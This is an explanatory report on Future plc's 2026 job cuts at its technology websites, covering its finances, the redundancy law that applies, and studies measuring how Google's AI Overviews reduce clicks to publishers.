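# Future's October 2026 redundancies and the effect of Google's AI Overviews on its technology websites

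## Future, its technology websites and their reliance on search

Future plc is a British publisher of about 170 specialist brands, mostly magazines and websites, including the technology sites TechRadar, Tom's Guide and Android Central. In the days before 5 October 2026, it told staff at those three sites that it was cutting jobs, for the second time that year. *Fresh redundancies at Future as tech brands hurt by AI Overviews* (Tobitt, 2026) quotes a memo in which the chief executive, Kevin Li Ying, attributed the cuts to changes in the industry "primarily driven by the decline in search".

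Li Ying described the jobs as "at risk of redundancy". Redundancy is the British term for dismissal because the employer no longer needs the job, and "at risk" means that the employer has proposed the dismissal but not made it final. He presumably meant by "the decline in search" that fewer readers now reach Future's sites through Google. Press Gazette, the trade publication that carried Tobitt's report, blamed AI Overviews in its headline. These are AI-written summaries that Google shows above the ordinary links in its search results. The passages Tobitt quotes from the memo don't mention AI. Whether "the decline in search" and "AI Overviews" are the same explanation depends a good deal on how a site like Tom's Guide finds its readers and earns money from them.

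### The company

Chris Anderson, who later ran the TED conferences, founded Future in 1985 to publish computer magazines. The company has its head office in Bath and a financial year that ends on 30 September. In Future's *2025 Full Year Results* (2025) it split its £739.2m of revenue between consumer media (B2C, for "business to consumer"), the price-comparison site Go.Compare, and business media (B2B). Consumer media breaks down further into websites and magazines:

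| Part of Future | Revenue, year to September 2025 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer websites and events | £246.2m | 33% |
| Consumer magazines | £247.2m | 33% |
| Go.Compare | £191.8m | 26% |
| Business media | £54.0m | 7% |

Future's websites, which most people in technology know it for, bring in about a third of its revenue. Magazines such as *Country Life* and *The Week* bring in about another third. Future also owns Go.Compare, where visitors enter their details once to see quotes from many insurers. The insurer pays Go.Compare when somebody buys a policy, and car insurance accounts for about 60% of Go.Compare's revenue.

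In December 2026 Future agreed to sell its business division to Stagwell, an American marketing group, for $74m, and it expects to complete the sale in January 2027. The division's 15 brands include ITPro and SmartBrief. Business Quarter's *Future agrees $74m B2B division sale* (2026) puts the price at about 4.2 times the division's adjusted EBITDA, which is a year's profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, excluding items the company treats as exceptional. The sale will leave Future with consumer media and Go.Compare, both of which have had a tough year, according to Conway's *Future sells B2B unit to focus on B2C and Go.Compare* (2026).

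The technology sites are part of Future's consumer division. In *Future plans 45 editorial redundancies at titles including Techradar and Tom's Guide*, a report on the year's first round of cuts, Tobitt (2026) describes TechRadar as a news and reviews site and Tom's Guide as a product reviews brand. Android Central covers phones and other devices that run Google's Android software, and its sister site Windows Central covers Microsoft's products. Future launched TechRadar and bought the other three. It acquired Tom's Guide with the consumer titles of the American publisher Purch in 2018, and Android Central and Windows Central with Mobile Nations in 2019.

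### From a search to a sale

A reader who types "best laptop" into Google may find, near the top of the results, a link to a TechRadar buying guide. The guide ranks laptops the staff have tested, gives a short verdict on each and links to shops that sell them. If the reader clicks through to the guide, the visit counts as one session, however many pages they go on to open. Future counts sessions with Google Analytics, Google's tool for measuring website traffic, and reported an average of 317 million a month in the year to September 2025.

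A visit can earn Future money in two ways. The first is programmatic advertising, in which software auctions the empty advertising spaces as the page loads, without a salesperson. Advertisers pay each time an advertisement appears, so this income follows the number of pages viewed quite closely. The second is affiliate income. If the reader clicks a link to buy a laptop, for example, the link carries a code that identifies Future to the shop, and the shop pays Future a commission if the reader completes the purchase.

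For a single buying guide the arithmetic looks roughly like this:

$$\text{income} = S\left(p \cdot a \cdot \frac{m}{1000} + c \cdot b \cdot v \cdot r\right)$$

Here *S* is the number of sessions, *p* the pages per session, *a* the advertisements per page and *m* the price of a thousand advertisements. In the second term, *c* is the share of sessions in which the reader follows a link to a shop, *b* the share of those that end in a purchase, *v* the average order value and *r* the commission rate. In an invented example, a guide gets 100,000 sessions of 1.5 pages, with six advertisements per page at £4 per thousand, and earns £3,600 from advertising. If 20% of sessions lead to a shop, 5% of those end in a purchase, the average order is £500 and the commission is 3%, the guide also earns £15,000 in commission from 1,000 orders.

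Real commission rates vary a lot between shops and products, but whatever the rate, income is proportional to *S*. Losing half the sessions halves the income, unless the remaining readers are unusually keen to buy. The cost of testing the laptops and writing the guide stays the same.

Future's own sales staff sell direct advertising to brands at a price agreed in advance. A laptop maker, for instance, might pay for its name to appear across Tom's Guide for a month, perhaps with sponsored articles and social media posts. In its *2026 Half Year Results* (2026), which cover October 2025 to March 2026, Future describes this income as "less or not at all dependent on website audience". This is true of campaigns already sold but less obviously true of later ones, because brands pay to advertise on Tom's Guide to reach its readers.

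In the same results, programmatic and affiliate income together made up 16% of group revenue. Future (2026) said in a statement the same day that direct advertising was twice the size of programmatic. Consumer digital advertising came to £69.5m in the half-year, so a third of it, about £23m, was programmatic. With £32.3m of affiliate income, the total is about £55m, which matches the reported 16% of the group's £349.1m revenue.

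### Why ranking high helped Future to grow

A person who searches for "best laptop" probably intends to spend several hundred pounds. Few other readers are worth as much to a publisher, and Google sent them free to the sites that ranked near the top. Most people who click at all choose one of the first few links, so a site ranked second earned far more than one ranked twentieth. It was therefore profitable to test many products, cover every variant of the question ("best laptop for students", "best laptop under £500"), and constantly update buying guides to keep their ranking.

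Owning many sites was also an advantage, because once a publisher has built advertising software, links to shops and a team that understands search, it can apply them to another site at little extra cost. Li Ying describes the method in the half-year results: "we playbook a revenue stream and apply it to our entire portfolio". A site that already ranked well but earned little from each visit was therefore worth more to Future than to its previous owner, which gave Future a reason to buy. After Purch and Mobile Nations, it bought the magazine publisher TI Media in 2020, then GoCo, the owner of Go.Compare, and Dennis Publishing, the owner of *The Week*, in 2021. Search traffic was not the only motive, as TI Media and Dennis came with large print businesses.

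At the end of September 2025, goodwill from acquisitions made up £1.0bn of Future's £1.6bn total assets. Goodwill is the amount a buyer pays for a business above the value of its identifiable net assets, and it largely reflects the profits the buyer expects to make later. If Future was counting on visits from Google to produce those profits, some of the goodwill also depended on that traffic.

All this buying makes raw revenue figures hard to read, and Future therefore also reports organic revenue change, which removes the effects of currency, acquisitions, disposals and closures. The difference can be large. In the half-year to March 2026 revenue from digital advertising in the UK rose by 12%, but organically it rose by 1%. Future had bought SheerLuxe, a fashion and lifestyle publisher, in January. (SheerLuxe is also a rather different purchase from Purch: Future explained it by the importance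 of media led by online creators.)

### AI Overviews and AI Mode

A buying guide earns money only if the reader leaves Google's page, and an AI Overview gives the reader less reason to do so. When a search triggers an Overview, a version of Gemini, Google's language model, writes a few paragraphs or a list based on pages the search has found, with links to some of them. A search for "best laptop" can produce a short list of laptops, with a reason for each, above the first ordinary link. Those reasons may come from reviews that now appear further down the screen.

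AI Mode is a separate form of Google Search that answers in conversation instead of giving a page of links. It splits a question into several narrower searches, runs them at the same time and writes one answer from the results. The reader can then ask a follow-up, such as "which of those has the best battery?", that would previously have meant another search or a second review. AI Mode still shows links, but mainly to support its answer.

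Google announced the launches on these dates:

| | US | UK | Main expansions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews | May 2024 | August 2024 | More than 100 countries in October 2024; more than 200 countries and territories by May 2025 |
| AI Mode | March 2025 as a test; May 2025 for everyone | July 2025 | 180 more countries in August 2025 |

Future's financial year starts in October, so the year to September 2025 was its first full financial year with AI Overviews in both of its main markets. The US accounted for £96.8m of its £141.4m in digital advertising revenue that year. Figures for British readers, such as those in Press Gazette's report on the October cuts, therefore cover the smaller part of the advertising business, in a market where AI Overviews launched three months later than in the US.

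Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry, reported on a survey in which 61% of respondents in the US and 64% in the UK said they had seen an AI-generated answer in search during the previous week. The share was lower in France, where Google had not yet introduced AI Overviews.

Users who see an answer may still click a link beneath it. A search after which the user visits no outside website is called a zero-click search. Such searches predate AI Overviews, as Google had long shown the weather, football scores and short extracts from web pages on the results page. Publishers worry that searches which once required an article may also end without a click. Caswell (2026), in the Tom's Guide article *What is Google Zero*, defines "Google Zero" as the industry's name for a future in which AI answers replace clicks to websites. Future uses the phrase in its "Google-Zero strategy", a plan to reach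 readers and earn money without relying on Google traffic.

### How much of Future depends on Google

Future and the press have given very different figures for the company's reliance on Google. In December 2025 Li Ying told investors that the risk from AI was lower than most people assumed. He said in the full-year results that website sessions made up 56% of Future's audience and that only 27% of those sessions came from Google Search. Together, these figures imply that Google Search accounted for about 15% of the audience. Five months later, *Future reveals it is still heavily reliant on Google as profit falls* (Tobitt, 2026) reported that at least 60% of revenue came from brands that rely on Google as a major source of traffic.

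Both sets of figures are Future's own. Tobitt's 60% comes from the half-year results, where Future sorts its brands by how they find their audience. "Destination" brands, which people seek out through many channels, bring in 9% of revenue. Brands "in transition", which still rely on Google as a major source of website traffic, bring in 45%, and "non-diversified" brands, which owe most of their audience and revenue to Google, bring in 15%. These two groups make up the 60%. The remaining 31% comes from "portfolio" brands that Future runs for cash. PPC Land's *Future PLC's Google problem* (2026) also gives 60% but calls Google a "primary" source for both groups, which is stronger than Future's wording for the brands in transition.

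The 60% is a poor measure of how much publishing income depends on search. Future classes Go.Compare, which brought in 26% of the half-year's revenue, as a brand in transition, so it seems to make up more than half of that 45%. Excluding Go.Compare, the brands that rely on Google account for about 34% of group revenue. Even that figure includes everything those brands earn, whether or not it came from Google visits.

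Li Ying's figures, by contrast, understate Future's reliance on Google. The 27% covers only Google Search. He counted Google News and Google Discover, the feed of recommended articles that Google shows on phones without a search, among the "other sources". In the same results he said that website sessions directly affect only 16% of revenue, but subscribers and direct advertisers may also have come to a title through its presence in search. Programmatic and affiliate income also have high margins, so they make up a larger share of profit than of revenue.

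These averages are of little use for the technology sites because they mix TechRadar and Tom's Guide with *Country Life*, a children's news magazine and a car insurance business. People tend to find buying guides by searching, and few readers visit a review site every day. Google Search very probably brings the technology sites well over 27% of their sessions, and programmatic and affiliate income very probably makes up well over 16% of their revenue.

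## The October 2026 redundancies and the cuts before them

Future gave staff the news in the week beginning 28 September 2026. Its financial year ended that Wednesday, 30 September. In a July stock exchange notice, *Appointment of Financial Advisers and Brokers*, Future had scheduled a trading update for the same day, to tell investors how the year had gone before it published full results.

The timing may be a coincidence, but companies have an accounting reason to announce redundancies just before their financial year ends. Under international accounting standards, a company can generally charge the cost of a restructuring to the current year only if, before the year ends, it has a detailed plan and has either told the people affected or started to carry it out. If Future told staff by the Wednesday, the redundancy payments probably reduce profit for the year to September 2026 rather than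 the following year.

Li Ying's memo also went out that week. In the passages Tobitt quotes, he attributes the redundancies first to the decline in search and then to "ongoing, broader shifts facing the entire media industry and Future directly". He says they are no reflection on the people losing their jobs, and admits that Future has made other such decisions in the past year. A chief executive has an obvious motive to blame outside causes, but the explanation is plausible at least for Tom's Guide, whose British audience is 55% smaller than before AI Overviews launched.

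The affected staff were in the UK, the US and Canada. Press Gazette names Android Central, Tom's Guide and TechRadar as "among" the titles they worked for, so there were probably others.

It is unclear how many jobs Future cut in October. The closest available figure is six, for Android Central, which is a count of the people listed on one website. British company law requires Future to publish its average number of employees each year, but the October departures will mostly affect the figure for the year to September 2027, which will also reflect the sale of the business division, new hires and any later cuts.

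### Android Central

According to Tobitt, the technology site The Verge reported that Future had laid off everyone at Android Central, including the editor-in-chief and the managing editor. The site's "about" page listed six dedicated staff. Future denied that it was closing Android Central. A spokesperson said that it "will continue to publish Android Central" and promised more information "in due course".

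Both accounts can be true. Future denied closing the site, but the statement Tobitt quotes doesn't deny that the staff had gone. A publisher can keep a site running without dedicated staff. Writers at TechRadar or Tom's Guide can supply articles about phones, freelancers can write others, and the old articles stay online.

There is also a financial case for doing so. A published buying guide costs almost nothing to keep online and earns money for as long as people visit it. But phone guides date quickly, and one that still recommends last year's models will tend to drop in Google's results. A site that stops paying for new work can therefore look very profitable for a few months before its traffic and earnings fall.

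Android Central was still online on Black Friday, 27 November, about eight weeks after the layoffs. A site that earns commission on phones would expect to do unusually well that day. The site's *Articles by Jay Bonggolto*, a news writer's profile page, had a menu linking to Black Friday deals, offers on the Pixel 11 and Galaxy S26 phones, and buying guides for Chromebooks, tablets and smartwatches.

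So Future was still steering readers towards shopping pages. This is weak evidence that anybody was writing new articles, because a site shows the same menu across its pages whether or not it has published anything that week, and a profile page can stay up after the writer's job has ended.

### The January restructure

The year's first round of redundancies began in the week of 19 January, when staff at the technology titles received an email proposing a "significant restructure" of the editorial operation. Tobitt reported that Future planned 45 redundancies and 15 new roles, a net loss of 30 jobs. She understood that the proposals covered staff in the UK and the US, and that Tom's Guide and TechRadar were among the hardest hit. Those two sites therefore went through two rounds in about eight months.

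The net figure is a count of jobs, so the number of people leaving could have ranged from 30, if staff at risk took all 15 new roles, to 45, if Future filled them all from outside. The email said the new roles "better reflect our strategy going forward", which suggests they weren't the old jobs under new titles. A month earlier, Li Ying had told investors that he wanted growth from content creators, e-commerce and more direct contact with readers, so the new roles were presumably in those areas.

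Future gave two different reasons for the January cuts. The email to staff said that changes in how readers find and consume its articles had "left us with no option". A spokesperson told Press Gazette that Future was cutting jobs in some parts of the company to concentrate on "future growth areas". Future bought SheerLuxe for £39.9m in the same week, which gives some support to the spokesperson's explanation.

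The January email, as quoted, doesn't mention search either. "How our content is distributed" could cover Google, but also social media and video. By October Li Ying was naming search as the main cause. Perhaps the decline had become worse, or perhaps he had simply become more willing to say so. TechRadar is an awkward case for a simple traffic explanation of the January round, because its British audience had hardly shrunk by then. (British readers are only part of its audience, though, and a site can lose its most valuable visits from search while its total holds up.)

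Press Gazette described the 45 redundancies as a proposal in January and wrote in October that Future had made them. Consultation therefore seems to have saved few of the jobs, unless the later article only repeated the original number.

### Windows Central's games team

Future also laid off most of the games team at Windows Central in 2026. 80 Level's *Windows Central Eliminates Most of Its Gaming Journalists* (2026) reports that Jez Corden, the site's executive editor, announced the layoffs on his podcast. He said that Future had ordered them the week before and that he was now the team's only full-time member, with freelancers helping to run the section. Rebecca Spear, the news and gaming editor, wrote on LinkedIn that she had lost her job. The size of the team, and so the number of people who left, is unclear.

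The date of the Windows Central cuts is also uncertain. 80 Level's article was online by 23 June 2026, which rules out the October round. January is most likely, because Future's proposals that month were for its technology titles, and Windows Central is one of them. Press Gazette also called October the second round of the year, and a separate Windows Central cut in the spring would have made it the third.

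However, Corden said that "pretty much every brand of Future" was affected, which sounds wider than 45 editorial jobs concentrated at Tom's Guide and TechRadar. He may have been exaggerating, or Future may have made smaller cuts that Press Gazette didn't count as a round. Until somebody dates the podcast episode, adding the Windows Central layoffs to the 45 could count them twice.

It is also hard to know how much search contributed to this cut, because games journalism was already shrinking at many publishers. 80 Level refers to reports that more than 1,200 full-time games journalists had lost their jobs in two years and not returned to the industry.

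### What "at risk" means in law

British employers choose the words "at risk" carefully because they are legally expected to consult staff before deciding on dismissals. A memo announcing that people had already lost their jobs would support a claim that Future had skipped the consultation.

The number of people at risk can be larger than the number of jobs an employer plans to cut. If a site has six reviewers and needs only four, the employer will normally put all six at risk, score them on criteria such as skills and experience, and dismiss two. It should also look for other work to offer them. An employee with two years' service can claim unfair dismissal if the employer handles this badly, and from January 2027 the requirement falls to six months.

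An employer that proposes to make 20 or more people redundant at one establishment within 90 days must consult a recognised trade union or, where there isn't one, representatives elected by the staff. It must give them in writing its reasons, the number of proposed redundancies and the method of selection. It must also discuss ways to avoid dismissals or reduce their number, and seek agreement, though it doesn't have to reach one. The employer must notify the government as well. The first dismissal cannot take effect until at least 30 days after consultation begins, or 45 days if the employer is proposing 100 or more redundancies.

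Future has used the longer period before. In 2014 Zillah Byng-Maddick, then its new chief executive, planned to "refocus and simplify" the company, and Engadget (2014) reported that the number of redundancies would depend on a 45-day consultation. That suggests Future was proposing at least 100 at one establishment. (Her complaint was almost the reverse of Li Ying's: the attempt to move to digital publishing had, she said, "diluted" the company's focus.)

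An employer that fails to consult properly may have to pay each person a "protective award". The maximum was 90 days' pay when Future proposed the January redundancies. The Employment Rights Act 2025 doubled it to 180 days from April 2026, before the October redundancies. For 25 people on £40,000 a year, the maximum is now nearly £20,000 each and £500,000 in total.

Neither round clearly reached the threshold of 20. The count covers one establishment, which usually means the office or unit to which people belong, so an employer that cuts 15 jobs in Bath and 15 in London may have no duty to consult collectively. Staff in New York don't count. If half of January's 45 redundancies were in the US, the other 22 or 23 would have reached the threshold only if nearly all of them were at one establishment. The 2025 act provides for a further threshold that counts redundancies across the whole company,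 but this is not due until 2027.

A British employment tribunal considers whether the employer needed fewer people to do a certain kind of work and whether it treated them fairly. It rarely examines whether the employer's account of its market is right, so the legal process is unlikely to test whether "the decline in search" is the true cause. A 35-year-old editor with six years' service is entitled to six weeks' statutory redundancy pay. The law caps a week's pay at about £750, so the editor would get up to about £4,500 unless the employer offers more.

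The rules in the US and Canada are mostly about notice. Canadian publishers come under provincial law, so the table uses Ontario, the most populous province, as its example.

| | When the rules for large cuts usually apply | Main duty | Maximum cost of ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | 20 or more redundancies at one establishment within 90 days | Consult for at least 30 days, or 45 days for 100 or more | 180 days' pay per person |
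| US (federal law) | 50 or more job losses at one site, if part or all of it closes or they make up a third of its staff | Give 60 days' notice | 60 days' pay and benefits per person, plus a civil penalty in some cases |
| Ontario | 50 or more dismissals at one establishment within four weeks | Give 8 weeks' notice, rising to 16 for 500 or more | Pay for the missing notice |

Some American states go further, such as New York, which requires 90 days' notice and covers smaller employers and smaller cuts. Below these thresholds, most American employers can dismiss somebody the same day and need not consult them or give them redundancy pay. Canadian employees are better protected because they have a right to individual notice or pay instead, and courts often award long-serving staff considerably more than the statutory minimum.

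Six people at Android Central would not alone reach any of the thresholds in the table. The difference in procedure may also explain why Li Ying wrote that jobs were "at risk" while The Verge reported that the staff had already been through layoffs. If most of the team worked in North America, Future could have dismissed them immediately, in the same week that it began consulting their British colleagues.

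Freelancers have even less protection, because they generally have no right to redundancy pay and don't count towards the British threshold. A publisher that replaces a full-time team with freelancers, as partly happened at Windows Central, can therefore make further cuts much more cheaply if traffic keeps falling.

### GamesRadar+ in December

Kerr (2026), in *GamesRadar+, PC Gamer, and Edge owner Future renews OpenAI partnership*, reported on 4 December that Future was cutting jobs "across the board", with layoffs at its games site GamesRadar+. This was probably a new round, and at least the third of the year, because he mentions the October cuts separately.

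Some of the departures may overlap, though. A British employee with eight years' service who learned from Future on 2 October that their job was at risk would leave at the end of December, after 30 days of consultation and the statutory eight weeks' notice. People from the October round could well have been working out their notice when Kerr's article appeared.

GamesRadar+ had not been among the titles Press Gazette named in October. Future classes all its games brands as "in transition", its label for brands that still rely on Google as a major source of traffic, so the decline in search could explain these cuts too. But the company had also just reported an annual loss of £202.2m and was running an efficiency programme, either of which might have led to job losses even if the site's traffic was holding up.

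Kerr's main subject was Future's decision to give ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's chatbot for companies, to all its staff. AI could also lead to job losses at Future by doing some of the work itself. Li Ying doesn't give that as a reason in the quoted parts of the October memo, and Future said the software was there to "support employees in their day-to-day work".

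## How AI Overviews reduce visits to websites

AI Overviews can explain job cuts at Future only if they reduce visits to websites. Google denies that they do this on a large scale, but the evidence that they do has become much stronger in the past year. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports an experiment in which Overviews reduced clicks to websites by 38% on the searches where they appeared. Across all searches, the reduction is roughly 15%.

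### What happens during a search

When somebody searches for "how to move WhatsApp chats to a new phone", which a site like Tom's Guide might answer in a how-to article, Google first decides whether to show an Overview. Google says it shows one when a summary would add something to the ordinary results and when it has "high confidence in the quality of the responses". But as *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) points out, Google doesn't publish its thresholds or the topics it leaves out, so a publisher can't tell in advance which of its articles will appear below a summary. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) did find that Overviews appeared more often on long searches, searches that began with a question word and searches with both a noun and a verb, all of which describe the WhatsApp search.

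Google then retrieves pages for Gemini to summarise. It says they come from the "top web results", so they are probably much the same articles the reader would have seen at the top of the page. This is the main point at which a website can lose the visit, because if the summary gives the steps for moving the chats, the reader can follow them without opening the original article.

Readers can still visit websites through links in an AI Overview. In spring 2025, Google highlighted up to three sources next to an Overview on desktop computers, with a button to show more. On phones, it might show no sources until the reader tapped "Show more". A site that used to rank first can therefore lose a visit to a competitor whose link appears in the Overview.

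AI Overviews also push the ordinary results down the page, and some readers who want an article will never scroll as far as the link they would once have clicked. McPhee (2026), in *Charity websites hit by rollout of Google AI answers*, gives the example of a search for "what to do when I get blood cancer", which produced a 270-word summary. Much of it came from the charity Blood Cancer UK, whose main link was now far down the page.

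Finally, the reader clicks a link, searches again or stops. A second search gives websites another chance of a visit, but it may produce another Overview, or the reader may continue in AI Mode. Chapekis and colleagues found that people left their browser after 26% of results pages with an Overview and 16% of those without.

### A rough formula

The total loss depends on how often Overviews appear and how much they reduce clicks when they do:

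$$L = q \times d$$

Here *L* is the share of visits lost, *q* is the share of searches that show an Overview, and *d* is the relative fall in the click rate when one appears.

Chapekis and colleagues at the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, provide numbers for both terms. They tracked the browsing of 900 American adults during March 2025 and recorded 68,879 different Google searches, about 18% of which produced an Overview. People clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with an Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one, so *d* is 7/15, or 47%. The loss is then 0.18 × 0.47, or a little over 8% of visits. People also clicked links inside the Overviews on about 1% of visits to those pages, which brings the loss down to about 7%.

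How often Overviews appear, which Google controls, matters as much as how far clicks fall when they do. The table varies how often they appear and keeps the fall in clicks fixed.

| Share of searches showing an Overview | Visits lost if clicks fall by 47% (Pew) | Visits lost if clicks fall by 38% (Agarwal and Sen) |
|---|---|---|
| 18% (Pew's panel, March 2025) | 8% | 7% |
| 42% (Agarwal and Sen's participants, early 2026) | 20% | 16% |
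| 67% (a set of searches that other researchers selected) | 31% | 25% |
| 100% | 47% | 38% |

A site can therefore lose a growing share of its search traffic because Google shows more Overviews, even if its rankings and its readers' habits stay the same. It is harder to say how quickly the share of searches with Overviews has risen. Pew's panel was meant to represent American adults, while Agarwal and Sen studied fairly active desktop users, so the increase from 18% to 42% is partly due to differences between the people studied. UCLA Anderson Review, a business school publication, puts the share at about a fifth of results pages.

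The formula also assumes that the searches with Overviews would otherwise have led to as many clicks as the rest. If they wouldn't, the exact version is

$$L = \frac{q \, c_1 d}{q \, c_1 + (1-q) \, c_0}$$

where *c₁* is the number of clicks per search that the Overview searches would have had without the Overview, and *c₀* the number on all other searches. If Overviews appear mainly on searches where few people click anyway, *c₁* is small and the simple formula exaggerates the loss. Pew's data can't show what *c₁* is, because nobody saw those searches without their Overviews. Measuring it takes an experiment.

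### The randomised experiment

Agarwal and Sen recruited Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and had them install an extension for Google's Chrome browser. For 374 people, chosen at random, the extension removed every Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. A control group of 396 saw Google as usual. Each person took part for two weeks in January or February 2026, and the two groups made about 70,000 searches in total.

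When a search triggered an Overview, people who could see it made 0.38 clicks to outside websites. People whose extension had hidden it made 0.61. Zero-click searches made up 72% of the total in the control group and 54% in the other. (Search Engine Journal, which covers search marketing, reported that clicks "rose 38%" when the researchers removed Overviews. They rose by about 60%, and 38% is the fall in the opposite direction.)

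On searches that didn't trigger an Overview, the extension had nothing to hide, and the two groups clicked about equally often (0.63 and 0.66 times per search), so it's unlikely that the second group simply contained people who click more. Over 95% of participants said they had noticed no change to Google or weren't sure, so they can't have been clicking more to please the researchers. After the first two weeks, the researchers rotated the groups. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality*, clicks fell among people who started seeing Overviews and rose among people who stopped.

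Agarwal and Sen revised their paper in June. According to PPC Land, the new figures are 39.8% fewer clicks, with Overviews on 41% of searches. They differ only slightly from the figures in the April draft.

Nearly all of the effect came from Overviews at the very top of the page, where Google put more than 80% of them. These cut clicks from 0.60 to 0.32 per search, while Overviews lower down made no measurable difference. Google chooses the position, however, so moving an Overview down might not prevent the loss. The first ordinary result lost the most clicks, falling from 0.23 to 0.12 per search, but the second and third lost at least as large a share, falling from 0.09 to 0.04 and from 0.05 to 0.02. Future built its technology sites to rank near the top, but a high ranking seems to give no protection once Google puts an answer above the first link.

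People in this experiment made about 98 searches each over the two weeks, with no clear difference between the groups, so extra searches didn't make up for the fewer clicks per search. The average person in the control group made 16 clicks from searches with Overviews and 35 from other searches. Hiding the Overviews added between seven and eight clicks per person, which means Overviews reduced total clicks to websites by about 13%. Averaging over searches instead of people gives about 15%, because heavy users of Google then count for more.

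Another 295 people got AI Mode for every search. They made 0.36 clicks per search, against 0.52 in the control group, even though the researchers counted a whole conversation as one search. This comparison is much less reliable because many of them removed the extension or found a way round it, and those who stayed presumably disliked AI Mode less than those who left. Even so, those who stayed rated their satisfaction with Google at 2.9 out of 5, against 4.0 in the other two groups.

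The experiment covered only paid volunteers in one country, all using Chrome on a desktop computer. An Overview takes up more of a phone's screen, so the loss of clicks on phones could be larger. The experiment also lasted only two weeks, which is too short to show how habits change. People may click less as they come to trust the summaries, or they may use Google more over several years because they like them. Still, I think the results clearly show that Overviews substantially reduce clicks, at least for people like the participants.

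### The effect on Wikipedia

Google launched AI Overviews in the US in May 2024 but not in Germany or France that year, which created a natural experiment. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compares visits from search engines to about half a million English Wikipedia articles with visits to the German versions of the same articles, and makes the same comparison with French.

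Between the five months before the launch and the eight months after it, average monthly search visits per article fell from 4,222.1 to 3,559.1 in English, or by 16%. In German they fell from 624.5 to 556.8, or by 11%. The estimated effect of Overviews is the part of the English fall that the German one doesn't account for:

$$1 - \frac{3559.1 / 4222.1}{556.8 / 624.5} \approx 5.5\%$$

The comparison with French gives 4.8%. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan put the loss at about 100 million visits a month.

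That is well below the experiment's 13% to 15%, but only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the US. If only American readers were affected, they made about 14% fewer visits. This match is probably partly luck, because Google launched Overviews in Britain and many other countries before the end of the period, and was showing them on fewer searches than it does now. The method also can't separate the effect of Overviews from anything else that affected English readers more than German ones after May 2024, such as faster adoption of ChatGPT.

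Wikipedia may not be typical either. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite research by Zhang and colleagues, who found that comments in Reddit communities increased after Overviews arrived. Google's summaries cite Reddit unusually often, and people go there to talk to each other as well as to look things up. A technology site is probably more like Wikipedia when readers want help with phone settings, and slightly more like Reddit when they want an opinion on whether a phone is any good.

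### Why simpler comparisons can mislead

Most of the figures that publishers quote come from comparing searches that show an Overview with searches that don't, but Google chooses which searches get one. Somebody who asks how many ounces are in a pound may never have intended to open a website, while somebody who types "Argos" almost certainly did. If Overviews appear mostly on the first kind of search, click rates will be lower there even if the Overviews have no effect.

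Chapekis and colleagues tried to allow for this by adjusting for the length and wording of each search and for differences between people. For a short search that isn't a question, the odds of a click were still only about half as high with an Overview as without one. They say they can't establish cause. They also collected the results pages on 10 and 11 April, up to six weeks after the searches, so some people may not have seen the Overviews recorded in the data. Random errors of that kind would tend to hide a difference between the two groups of pages rather than create one. Google has dismissed Pew's findings as the product of "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset".

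The experiment helps show how much the problem matters. People in the control group clicked 0.38 times per search with an Overview and 0.63 times without one, so a simple comparison gives a fall of 40%. The true effect of Overviews, measured by hiding them at random, was a fall of 38%. The simple comparison was almost right for these people, at least, so Pew's 47% seems more believable than it did in 2025.

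Comparisons over time are less reliable. PPC Land cites figures from Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, on searches with Overviews across 42 client organisations. Between June 2024 and September 2025, the click rate fell by 61% on ordinary results and by 68% on advertisements. But Agarwal and Sen found no effect of Overviews on clicks on advertisements. Either their measurement was too imprecise to detect one, or something besides Overviews was reducing the click rates of Seer's clients. The German Wikipedia articles lost 11% of their search visits without any Overviews, so such changes can be large.

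Ahrefs, which sells software for tracking search rankings, published the most widely quoted estimates. In April 2025 it found that Overviews reduced clicks on the top-ranking page by 34.5%. In February 2026 it found that the reduction had grown to 58%. The experiment's figure for the first result under a top-of-page Overview was about 48%, between Ahrefs's two estimates.

### What publishers report

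*Google search traffic to leading UK publishers set to halve* (Reeves, 2026) describes a study of eight large British publishing groups, covering 10.8 billion pageviews over six months. The Association of Online Publishers, a British trade body, commissioned the study from the consultancy DJB Strategies. Visits from ordinary Google results fell by 7.1% between the first and second quarters of 2025. Reeves writes that if this continues, Google will deliver half as many pageviews by the third quarter of 2027.

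The projection extends a single quarterly fall of 7.1% over the ten quarters between the start of 2025 and the third quarter of 2027, which leaves 0.929¹⁰, or 48%, of the original traffic. But traffic often differs between winter and spring, with the news and the weather, and comparing the second quarter of 2025 with the same quarter of 2024 would have removed most of that difference. The study also lacks a comparison group, such as the German Wikipedia articles, to show what would have happened without Overviews.

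When the association published the study in July 2026, its projection already implied a fall of about 31% since early 2025. The eight groups must know from their own records whether that happened. Until they publish that data, the 7.1% figure is useful evidence that search traffic was falling at large British publishers, but the projected halving is little more than an illustration.

Other publishers tend to report their worst figures. DMG Media, which owns the *Daily Mail*, told Britain's competition regulator that click rates had fallen by as much as 89% in 2025, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*. That was the largest fall, and a publisher that wants the regulator to act has good reason to choose it.

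### Google's reply

Google set out its position most fully in August 2025, in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*. It said that total clicks from ordinary results to websites were "relatively stable year-over-year" and that it was sending slightly more "quality clicks", meaning visits after which people don't quickly return to Google. It also criticised outside studies for using poor methods and isolated examples.

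The claim that total clicks have held steady could be true even if publishers are losing visits. If Overviews reduce clicks per search by 15%, the number of searches has to grow by about 18% to keep the total steady, and Google says that people are searching more. But the extra clicks could go to other websites, such as shops and forums. The comparison was also with the previous summer, when American users already had Overviews, so it doesn't show how their introduction affected clicks.

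Liz Reid, who runs Google Search, has said that Overviews reduce "bounce clicks", in which somebody opens a page and leaves at once, but Agarwal and Sen's experiment doesn't support this. If she were right, bounces should have made up a larger share of clicks when the researchers hid Overviews. Search Engine Journal reports that, with or without Overviews, about four in ten clicks led back to the results page and about 18% of visits ended within ten seconds. Time spent on the websites was also about the same.

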